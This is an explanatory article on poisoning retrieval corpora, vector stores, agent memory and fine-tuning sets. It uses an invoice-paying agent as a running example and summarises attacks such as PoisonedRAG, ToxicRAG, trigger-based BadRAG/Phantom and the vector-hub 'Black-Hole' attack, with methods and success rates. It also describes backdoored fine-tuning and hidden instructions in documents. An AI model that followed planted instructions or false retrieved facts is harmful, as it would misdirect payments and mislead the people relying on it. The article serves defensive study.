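# Data poisoning of AI agents through retrieval corpora, vector stores and fine-tuning sets

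## What is being poisoned, and who can poison it?

Data poisoning means planting data in a data store or training set so that a system that later uses it behaves as the attacker wants. The practice predates large language models. For example, spammers can weaken a filter that learns from user reports by repeatedly reporting their own mail as legitimate from many accounts. Language models give attackers more to target because they take in outside material both during training and in use, when they read documents, database entries and sometimes their own earlier notes. The system's operators often did not write this material themselves.

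What a poisoned model can do depends on what its owner has connected it to. A reporting system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about company policy, outputs only text for a person to read. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as tool calls or commands and reading their results.

### The agent loop

An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It assembles a context, which is all the text the model sees: standing instructions from the developer, the task, a list of available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The text the model outputs may include a request to call a tool. If it does, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps.

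Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe agents in much the same way in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also point out the flaw behind many of the attacks, which is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name. A tool result is supposed to be data, but the model reads it in the same stream of text as its instructions.

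As an example, an accounts agent handles invoices for a company that buys from a few hundred suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the rules for that supplier (payment terms, the bank account on file, the amount above which a manager must approve) and checks its notes from earlier sessions. It then calls a payment tool and writes a new note. Before putting the agent to work, the company trained the underlying model further on 5,000 past cases so that it would handle invoices the way the company's clerks do. A reporting version would read the same material and then write a recommendation for a clerk, who would decide whether to pay.

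### How a document reaches the model

The supplier rules run to far more text than anyone would want to paste into every context, so the agent fetches only what seems relevant. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetching documents relevant to a query and placing them in the model's context before it answers or acts. The documents available for fetching make up the corpus. A typical pipeline works like this:

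1. A program splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
3. A vector store, which is a database of embeddings, keeps each vector alongside its passage.
4. When a query comes in, the pipeline embeds the query too and compares it with the vectors in the store. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between query vector $q$ and passage vector $d$, which is $\frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$. The store returns the top-k, the k nearest items, where k might be 5 or 10.
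5. The program places those k passages in the context, and the model continues from there.

Step 4 selects passages by similarity alone. The cosine score does not reflect who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so unless a developer adds a separate check, a forged supplier rule is ranked the same way as the real one. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, a practitioner's account, argues that vector databases were built for fast similarity search, not for settings where someone is trying to manipulate the results. He also says security teams tend to treat the user's question as untrusted but trust whatever the knowledge base returns, although both end up in the same prompt.

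More people may be able to write to a corpus than its owner supposes. Schneider lists document uploads, data integrations and compromised pipelines as ways in. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a risk entry from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds insiders and unverified data providers, and notes that some poisoning is accidental. If the pipeline at the accounts agent's company indexes the purchasing portal, a supplier who uploads a price list there contributes to the corpus.

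Agent memory, a store that the agent writes to and retrieves from in later sessions, often runs on the same machinery. Because the agent does the writing, an outsider may not need access to the store if he can get the agent to read something and record it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the core of the problem as agents carrying untrusted input forward instead of only processing it.

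### Learning from past cases

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an agent, the natural example is a trajectory, the record of one task: the observations the agent received and the actions it took. Write a trajectory as $\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, with observations $o$ and actions $a$. In the usual supervised form, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

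$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

summed over all the trajectories in the set. In words, the model becomes more likely to take the recorded action whenever it has seen the recorded history. The formula has no term for whether the action was a good one. That judgement has to come from whoever selected the trajectories.

Suppose that 50 of the company's 5,000 cases show a clerk skipping the bank-account check on invoices that carry a particular reference code. Training pushes the model towards skipping the check when the code appears, and towards performing it otherwise. If the push is strong enough the model has acquired a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, with the code as the trigger. (Experiments have produced backdoors of this kind in agents.)

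Fine-tuning data can come from logs, contractors, public datasets or the output of other models. Vassilev and colleagues note that instruction tuning and training on human feedback may draw on large numbers of human participants by design, which gives an attacker many opportunities to contribute poisoned data. They also note that when a dataset consists of web addresses, an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the content. A company that trains on its own agent's logs may carry the effects of an earlier attack into the next version of the model.

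### Four places to plant poison

An attacker who wants the accounts agent to pay the wrong account can therefore target the supplier documents, the vectors that index them, the agent's notes, or the cases it learned from.

| Place | What the attacker must be able to write to | When the poison acts | How long it lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Any source the pipeline ingests, such as a shared folder, a wiki or a supplier portal | When a query retrieves the planted passage | Until someone deletes or corrects the document and updates the index | Delete the document and every passage made from it |
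| Vectors | The vector store itself, or the step that computes embeddings | When a query's embedding falls near a planted vector | Until someone replaces the vectors; correcting the source documents is not enough | Recompute the embeddings from trusted documents with a trusted embedding model |
| Agent memory | The memory store, or anything the agent reads and may turn into a note | In a later session that recalls the note | Across sessions, and longer if the agent copies it into new notes | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it, which takes a record of where each note came from |
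| Fine-tuning set | Training examples, at any point before training | After training; with a backdoor, when the trigger appears | As long as the model stays in service, possibly through further training | Retrain from a clean earlier model on cleaned data; deleting the examples changes nothing in a trained model |

The corpus and the vectors overlap, since every planted document is converted into vectors. They get separate rows because an attacker with write access to the vector store can pair a vector with text it does not represent, so that the passage is retrieved for unrelated queries. Uploading a document does not allow this.

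In every row, the harm can come long after the poisoning. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and catalogues 284 distinct attacks. Of the 34 that poison memory or a retrieval corpus, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the poisoned content. All 19 backdoor attacks take effect when a trigger appears, though the reviewers acknowledge that this partly follows from how they defined the class. A test that gives an agent one document and checks its next reply can miss both kinds of attack.

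The last column of the table is the least studied. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues extracted, 247 try to prevent an attack, 14 repair a compromised state, for instance by cleaning memory or removing poisoned documents, and 2 support recovery after an incident. These counts cover what researchers have written about, so they are weak evidence of what companies do in practice. Still, a company that has just discovered a forged supplier rule needs repair and recovery, which few of these safeguards provide.

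### Facts, examples and instructions

Poisoned content can be a false fact, a false example or an instruction. A false fact is the simplest kind, such as a passage stating that a supplier has moved to a new bank account. It contains no command, but an agent that accepts it will send money to a thief while carrying out its assigned job. A false example gives the agent a case to imitate, such as a note recording that last month's invoice was processed without the usual check. False examples can be placed in the context, where models tend to continue patterns, or in fine-tuning data, as with the 50 doctored cases. An instruction is text telling the model to do something its user did not ask for.

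Schneider recommends scanning documents for command-like phrasing before indexing them. This is a reasonable filter for instructions, but it won't catch a forged notice of new bank details, which reads exactly like a real one.

Data poisoning overlaps with indirect prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Content counts as poisoning because of where it is kept and as injection because it is an instruction, so it can be both. A command in the body of an email that the accounts agent reads once and discards is only an injection, while the forged bank details in the corpus are only poisoning. A supplier document in the corpus with a hidden command in it is both. So is an example of data poisoning from OWASP's vector entry, a CV with white-on-white text that directs a hiring system to recommend the candidate.

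The standard definitions of data poisoning differ in what they cover. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker controls. Control of training data makes data poisoning possible, while control of resources that the model ingests at runtime makes indirect prompt injection possible. This puts a planted document in a retrieval corpus under prompt injection, a poor fit when the document states a false fact but contains no instructions. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning more broadly, as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Truong-Le and colleagues classify attacks by their decisive mechanism, so an attack counts as memory or retrieval poisoning only if it could not work without the poisoned store. Applying such a rule takes judgement, and two coders who independently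 sorted the same 159 attacks into the review's eight classes agreed on 79% of them.

OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition of its list. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, data and model poisoning now ranks fifth and covers subversion of fine-tuning, while vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth with the same scope as before. The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, with an entry on memory and context poisoning that covers retrieval stores, memory and context windows, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. A hidden command in a supplier document could plausibly fall under four entries across the two lists, so tallies of incidents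 by category need careful reading.

### What the numbers count

Studies of poisoning usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves a goal that each study defines for itself. Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. For the accounts agent, these could mean blocking payments, redirecting a payment, leaking contract terms, or getting the model to do something its owner has forbidden.

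Even when the attacker's aim is the same, success can be measured at several stages. In 100 hypothetical trials of the forged bank details, the planted passage reaches the top-k in 80, so a study of retrieval could report 80% success. The agent requests a transfer to the wrong account in 40, which a study of the agent's decisions could report as 40%, or as 50% if it counts only the trials in which the agent saw the passage. The money leaves in 20, because an approval rule stops the other transfers, so a study of completed harm could report 20%. All of these figures are correct, but comparing different measures across papers can make a weak attack look stronger than a good one. The error rate without any poison matters too, since agents also make mistakes when they aren't under attack.

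The poison rate is the share of a corpus or training set that the attacker planted. The 50 doctored cases among 5,000 make a rate of 1%. The rate can be misleading for a corpus, because retrieval selects only the documents nearest to the query. Schneider reports that in PoisonedRAG, a study of planted documents, planting five per target question gave success rates above 90% in a knowledge base of millions, a poison rate below 0.001%. An attacker targeting one supplier needs only enough passages to dominate the top-k results for queries about that supplier. Adding a million unrelated documents to the corpus would lower the poison rate but leave the attack almost as easy.

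## How does a planted document change what a system answers?

Question answering is the simplest setting for studying planted documents. The system writes a short answer, which a researcher can check against the correct answer and the attacker's. The system takes no other action, so the results give a baseline for systems in which the model also controls tools.

### Getting a passage retrieved

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, opened this line of research with an attack on retrieval alone. They wanted a passage that would turn up for as many different questions as possible. Given a sample of questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$, a query encoder $E_q$ and a passage encoder $E_p$, they looked for the passage

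$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E_q(q_i)^\top E_p(a'),$$

which is the one with the highest average similarity to the sample. Their program starts from a real passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). It picks a token at random, uses the embedding model's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the average most, makes the swap, and repeats this for 5,000 steps. To produce several passages, it first groups similar questions and then builds one passage per group.

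An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for a question the program had not seen. Against Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled question-passage pairs, a single passage succeeded on 84% of the test questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real Google searches answered from Wikipedia. Models trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. Against one of them, 50 passages succeeded on only 19% of questions, and the attack needed 500 passages to succeed on at least half the questions against every model.

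The attacker also needs the embedding model's parameters. Passages built for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar model and never on a model from a different family. They had no effect on BM25, an older method that ranks passages by shared keywords. The passages read as gibberish, which makes them easy to filter.

A planted document can be retrieved without changing the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested passages of this kind in a question-answering system. The passages made up 99% of the top-five results on the Natural Questions (NQ) dataset, but the system gave the attacker's chosen answer for only 1% of questions.

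### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues wanted to control the answer itself. Their attacker picks $M$ target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$, chooses a wrong answer $R_i$ for each, and plants $N$ texts per question. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the original corpus, $\Gamma$ for the planted texts and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$ for the $k$ texts that the system retrieves from the two combined. The attacker's objective is

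$$\max_{\Gamma} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i; \mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is just the attack success rate. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the model, so there is no way to optimise the expression directly.

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for each planted text. To meet the retrieval condition, the text must be among the top-k results for its question. To meet the generation condition, it must lead a model given only that text as context to produce the chosen answer. The two conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question meets the retrieval condition but contains no answer, and on NQ it succeeded only 3% of the time.

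The attacker builds the text from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining two strings. The attacker starts with $I$, about 30 words written by a language model to support the wrong answer, and then asks a model the question with only those words as context. If the model doesn't give the wrong answer, the attacker tries again, up to 50 times. On average, one to three attempts were enough.

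$S$ gets the text retrieved. In the black-box setting the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply sets $S = Q$, putting the question in front of the claim, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters and solves

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q), f_T(S' \oplus I)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the retriever's encoders for questions and texts. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens much as Zhong and colleagues did, taking about 26 seconds per text.

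The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets: NQ, with a corpus of 2.7 million texts; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, with 5.2 million; and MS-MARCO, built from Bing searches, with 8.8 million. With five planted texts per question and $k = 5$, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions against Google's PaLM 2. Its success rate was at least 88% across all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. The white-box attack, which uses the retriever's parameters, did only slightly better, and in some cases did worse. Zou and colleagues suspect that its token swaps slightly damage the meaning of the text.

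Their scoring counted an answer as a success if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere. This sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, as when GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. Success rates on NQ were usually lower when answers were checked by hand, but by no more than 8 percentage points.

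### Why a large corpus protects so little

Suppose a clerk asks a reporting version of the accounts system which bank account to use for a supplier, and the pipeline retrieves $k = 5$ passages. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Place | Clean corpus | With five planted passages | With five planted and five extra genuine passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment rule, 0.78 | Planted, 0.91 | Genuine, 0.92 |
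| 2 | Last invoice, 0.72 | Planted, 0.89 | Planted, 0.91 |
| 3 | Contract, 0.69 | Planted, 0.88 | Genuine, 0.90 |
| 4 | Contact sheet, 0.66 | Planted, 0.86 | Planted, 0.89 |
| 5 | Delivery terms, 0.63 | Planted, 0.84 | Planted, 0.88 |

The planted passages score highly because each one opens with a question very similar to the clerk's. The real payment rule is still in the corpus, but it has dropped to sixth place, so the model never reads it. Adding a million unrelated documents, the closest of which scores 0.45, wouldn't change the top five. The attacker has to beat 0.63 to get one passage into the top five, and needs five passages above 0.78 to push out every genuine one. Only documents about the same question can raise those thresholds, as the extra genuine passages do in the last column.

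Zou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their black-box attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 95% when they moved the NQ questions to a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, nearly eight times the size of the original.

The attack succeeded more often when more of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. On NQ, the black-box attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text among the five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Retrieving more texts lowers the poisoned share and so weakens the attack, but slowly. On HotpotQA, with 50 texts retrieved and only five planted, the attack still worked on 41% of questions.

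### From five documents to one

An attacker may get only one chance to write to a corpus, and by these figures a single PoisonedRAG text works about half the time alongside four clean texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with only one text per question. The text includes the question, mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the attacker's answer as current. The AS version uses a fixed template for this text, and the AK version uses a language model to rewrite the template to read like ordinary reference material.

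AuthChain, another attack from 2025, fabricates a chain of evidence and adds an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas into a story about how knowledge changed. The paper's example is the question of who played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted passage says that earlier cast lists credited Wise by mistake, cites invented "newly catalogued" studio contracts as the correction, and claims that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. If the system also retrieves a genuine cast list, the planted passage gives the model a reason to treat that list as outdated.

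Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on four models, using 100 questions per dataset and one planted document per question. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most vulnerable model.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
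| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG did best in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model and tied with CorruptRAG-AK in the other, even though its documents ranked lower in retrieval. On NQ, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. This suggests that a document's wording matters a good deal once the document is in the top five.

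The exact margins are less reliable. The NQ index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, and each figure comes from a single run. Lu and colleagues also can't guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions. ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of NQ questions against Llama-3-8B in the main comparison, but on 71% in their test of different retrievers with the same nominal settings. That 17-point difference is more than three times ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain in the main comparison. The much larger gap between PoisonedRAG and the attacks that explain away the correct answer is harder to attribute to noise.

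### Attacks set off by a word

PoisonedRAG and its single-document successors need a separate text for each question. Phantom and BadRAG, both from 2024, target every question that contains a chosen trigger, such as the name of a company. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and uses the retriever's parameters to construct a passage whose embedding is close to questions with the trigger and far from questions without it. The rest of the passage is meant to make the model refuse to answer.

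Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran BadRAG and Phantom and got much weaker results than the original papers had reported. On NQ, BadRAG forced a refusal on 35% of triggered questions and Phantom on none. The cause seems to be the similarity measure. Their retriever used cosine similarity, and when they switched to the dot product, the rates rose to 81% for BadRAG and 97% for Phantom. The dot product doesn't divide by the length of the vectors, so a passage can score higher by having a longer embedding as well as one that points the right way. AgentPoison, an attack designed for agents that also optimises the trigger, worked on 99% of NQ questions even with cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested these attacks only for refusals, so their rates don't show how often a trigger could produce a chosen false answer.

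PoisonedRAG doesn't depend on this choice. Zou and colleagues got 97% on NQ with the dot product and 99% with cosine similarity.

### If the attacker doesn't know the exact question

A black-box attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the retriever but knows the exact wording of the target question. The attack works nearly as well when the attacker knows only roughly what someone will ask. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each question, then tested the poisoned system with them. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

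Larger changes to the query reduce the attack's success more. Zhang and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations in which the system rewrote the last question using everything said before it. The attacks became less effective, which they attributed to the rewritten queries matching the planted texts less closely. Zou and colleagues also tested a model that ran its own searches in a loop before answering, and black-box attacks succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets. They didn't isolate the reason, but a model that writes its own queries may well search for something the attacker didn't anticipate.

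The attack also rarely affects questions it doesn't target. Among 1,000 other NQ questions, black-box texts reached the top five results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. This limits the damage an attacker can do, but it also leaves few signs that anything is wrong. Some questions are easy to predict anyway. For example, a supplier knows that someone at the company will eventually ask where to send his payment.

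### If true documents compete

The standard datasets contain few passages that support the correct answer to each question. Zhang and colleagues found that for most NQ questions, even without an attack, only one of the top five passages did so. They therefore added either 5 or 30 accurate passages per target question and ran the attacks again, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. The table gives success rates for two of the 13 attacks in their benchmark. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD contains questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

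| Dataset | PoisonedRAG (black-box), original corpus | 5 added | 30 added | CorruptRAG-AK, original corpus | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

Five passages for each of 100 target questions add up to 500 in a corpus of millions. On NQ, adding those 500 cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, whereas the extra 18 million passages in Zou and colleagues' test had barely changed it. CorruptRAG-AK withstood the added passages best, probably because its text already includes a reply to the passages that contradict it.

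Two features of the experiment make these results hard to generalize. Each added passage opened with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. Ordinary duplicates of a fact, such as a bank account that appears on dozens of old invoices, lack that advantage, so they would probably help less than the table suggests. The CorruptRAG figures also can't be results for a single planted text. Zhang and colleagues measure retrieval with the F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. One planted text among five retrieved can score at most 0.33, but CorruptRAG-AK scored 0.95 on NQ.

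An attacker might also have to compete with other attackers. For example, two thieves who plant documents with different bank account numbers would compete for the same five places among the retrieved documents. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sets up such contests with eight plausible wrong answers per question.

### Newer models

PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on NQ in the benchmark, well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the model that wrote the planted texts, rather than to the newer model that answered the questions. They had used GPT-4o-mini to write the texts, and it often failed to produce one that passed the attacker's own check. When they used a better model, GPT-4.1, black-box success rose to 84% against GPT-4o-mini and was also 84% against GPT-4.1.

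They also ran the attacks against ten models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All were substantially vulnerable, though Claude resisted much better than the rest, especially when the attacker wanted a specific false answer. These models date from early 2025 or before, and those in Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so neither set of results establishes how the largest current models behave.

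Most of the test questions also concern public facts, which a model may have learned in training. In one of Zou and colleagues' failed trials, GPT-3.5 correctly named the acetate ion although a planted passage stated that it was now the sulfate ion. The passage also mentioned the old name, which may have helped the model answer correctly. A model won't have learned a supplier's bank account details in training, so it can draw only on the retrieved passages.

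## How can a few vectors dominate a vector store?

PoisonedRAG needs a separate set of texts for each question it targets. An attacker who can write vectors directly into the store can make planted passages turn up for a large share of queries, without knowing what anyone will ask. Such attacks rely on hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

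Hubs also arise naturally. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 images. If the results were spread evenly, each image would be the top result for five captions, but the most common natural hub was the top result for 102. An image the researchers altered to act as a hub was the top result for 21,136.

### Why the centre is close to everything

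Embeddings from one model tend to point in broadly the same direction. Write each stored unit vector as

$$x_i = m\,u + \sqrt{1-m^2}\;z_i,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector in the mean direction, $m$ is the length of the component that all the vectors share, and $z_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$ that holds whatever is particular to text $i$. For unit vectors, cosine similarity is just the dot product, so

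$$x_i \cdot x_j = m^2 + (1-m^2)\,z_i \cdot z_j \approx m^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i \cdot u = m.$$

The approximation works because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Since $m$ is less than 1, it is larger than $m^2$. With $m = 0.6$, two unrelated vectors have a similarity of 0.36, but each has a similarity of 0.60 with the mean direction. A vector planted in that direction is closer to every stored vector than the stored vectors typically are to one another.

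The central vector also has to score higher than the closest unrelated vector, which is a harder test. Among $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest cosine with a given direction is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$. For a million vectors in 768 dimensions this is 0.19, so the closest unrelated vector has a cosine of $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.19 = 0.48$, below the central vector's 0.60. In 10 dimensions, a million vectors would fill the space so densely that many would be closer than the central one.

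*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The centre is probably closer to a given vector than any other stored vector is, if the effective number of dimensions is large compared with the logarithm of $n$ and no single direction accounts for too much of the variance. In the paper's simulations, the centre was almost never the closest in 10 dimensions but was the closest 100% of the time in 1,000.

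The value 0.6 is realistic for some models. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured a mean cosine of 0.364 between query embeddings from BGE-base, an open embedding model, and the square root of 0.364 is 0.60. Across five models, the mean cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.74.

### Why attackers use many centres

A document that matches the query well still ranks above a vector planted at the global centre. If a clerk asks about a supplier's payment terms and the real rule scores 0.75, the planted vector, at 0.60, ranks below it. The planted vector can only fill places in the results that good matches leave open.

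Attackers therefore group the vectors by topic and use the centre of each group. Texts about supplier payments have more in common with one another than with the rest of the store, so their shared component is longer. If its length is 0.85, two typical members of the group have a similarity of about 0.72, but each has a similarity of 0.85 with the group's centre, which is enough for a vector placed there to outrank the real rule.

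### The Black-Hole Attack

Li and colleagues named their attack after the region around the centre, which is almost empty in real data but attracts many queries. The attacker collects a set of embeddings, groups them into clusters with k-means and averages each cluster to find its centre. The attacker then generates vectors very close to each centre, attaches any text to them and inserts them into the store.

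At a poison rate of about 1%, planted vectors filled roughly 30% of the top-10 places when the attacker used one global centre. Li and colleagues report roughly 80% with cluster centres, but their detailed results support that figure only for HotpotQA, where the share ranged from 65% to 81% depending on the embedding model and index type. It ranged from 46% to 59% on NQ and from 30% to 58% on MS-MARCO. They also report an attack success rate, a looser measure that gives the share of queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten. This rate reached 94% on HotpotQA with an exact search.

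One per cent is not a small number of vectors. With HotpotQA's 5.2 million texts, the attacker plants about 52,000. Most clusters held between 500 and 1,000 vectors, which works out at five to ten planted vectors per cluster, about enough to fill a top ten. This may be why raising the poison rate to 1.5% added almost nothing. At 0.1%, planted vectors still took 41% of the places on HotpotQA, 15% on MS-MARCO and 17% on NQ. (The text of the appendix gives different figures for HotpotQA, but these agree with the main experiment.)

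The attacker always needs some way to get vectors into the store. Li and colleagues tested four levels of read access.

| What the attacker can read | How he finds the centres | Share of top-10 places taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every vector in the store | Clusters the stored vectors | HotpotQA 77%, MS-MARCO 55%, NQ 53% |
| A tenth of the vectors | Clusters that tenth | HotpotQA 62%, MS-MARCO 19%, NQ 26% |
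| Nothing in the store, but he can run the same embedding model | Embeds questions from public datasets and clusters those | HotpotQA 93%, MS-MARCO 39%, NQ 81% |
| A public dataset that includes its embeddings | Clusters the published vectors, then uploads a poisoned copy | 71–76% on three such datasets |

The third attacker can't see the store but often does better than the first, because questions and documents occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space, even when they concern the same topic. Vectors built from other people's questions therefore land closer to future queries than vectors built from the documents do. The third attacker took more than 30% of the places on 10 of 14 datasets. On the other four, queries and documents had very similar embeddings, which removed the advantage.

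A large corpus offered little protection: among 138 million documents, planted vectors took 64% of places in the search results when the attacker used the stored vectors and 82% when the attacker used public questions. Relevant documents helped more than size, since the attack weakened for queries that had many close matches in the store. PoisonedRAG also weakened when researchers added true passages about the target question.

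Li and colleagues also ran the attack on LongRAG, a complete question-answering system. They scored its answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Dataset | F1 before poisoning | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 |

Many RAG systems use a second model to rerank the retrieved texts. Reranking did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded more than 80% of the time even when the reranker had the most candidates to choose from. The F1 scores show that the answers got worse, but they don't measure how often the system repeated something the attacker had written.

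A passage retrieved for every topic is poorly suited to spreading a false fact, because few of the queries will concern that fact. It is better suited to carrying a hidden instruction, which can work whatever the query is about. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the uses of hubs, since one planted item could carry the same instruction into answers on many unrelated subjects.

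### Turning an image into a hub

In the attack by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the attacker uploads an ordinary-looking image and lets the system embed it, rather than inserting a vector directly. To prepare the image, the attacker averages the embeddings of 100 captions to find their centre. A program then adjusts the image's pixels over 1,000 steps, using the embedding model's gradients to move the image's embedding closer to that centre. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 255, so the picture still looks much as it did.

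A single centre was enough here because images and captions match each other only loosely. With ImageBind, the embedding model in the main experiment, an image and its own caption had an average cosine of 0.311. Two random captions had an average cosine of 0.219, so by the derivation above, each caption should have a cosine of about 0.47 with the centre of all captions. The measured value was 0.454. The altered image couldn't match the centre exactly, but its average cosine with the captions was 0.392, still higher than the average between an image and its own caption.

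When the queries are also images, true matches are much closer, and the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 88%. An attacker can also target one topic by averaging only the captions in one cluster. Hubs made this way ranked first for every caption in their own cluster and for 9% of captions overall.

These results are for an attacker who has the embedding model. Hubs built on other models came first for about 76% of queries when the target was a close relative of one of those models, but for well under 1% when the target's architecture was different. Hubs built on a public model reached the top five for 32% of queries in a demonstration image-search system from Pinecone, a vector database company.

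### Finding a text that lands in the right place

An attacker who can only submit documents has a harder job than one who can write vectors, because he has to find a text that the embedding model places at his target point. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) explains that gradients don't pass directly into text, because the model first looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary. The best point in the embedding space may not correspond to any valid text, according to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024).

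Attackers can get fairly close to a target vector, however. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) built texts by swapping tokens, much as Zhong and colleagues had, and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.864 with their target vectors. In the example above, if the rest of the text's embedding is unrelated to the queries, the global centre's similarity would fall from 0.60 to about 0.52, and the cluster centre's from 0.85 to about 0.73. The text aimed at the cluster centre would then rank below the payment rule, at 0.75, which the planted vector had outranked.

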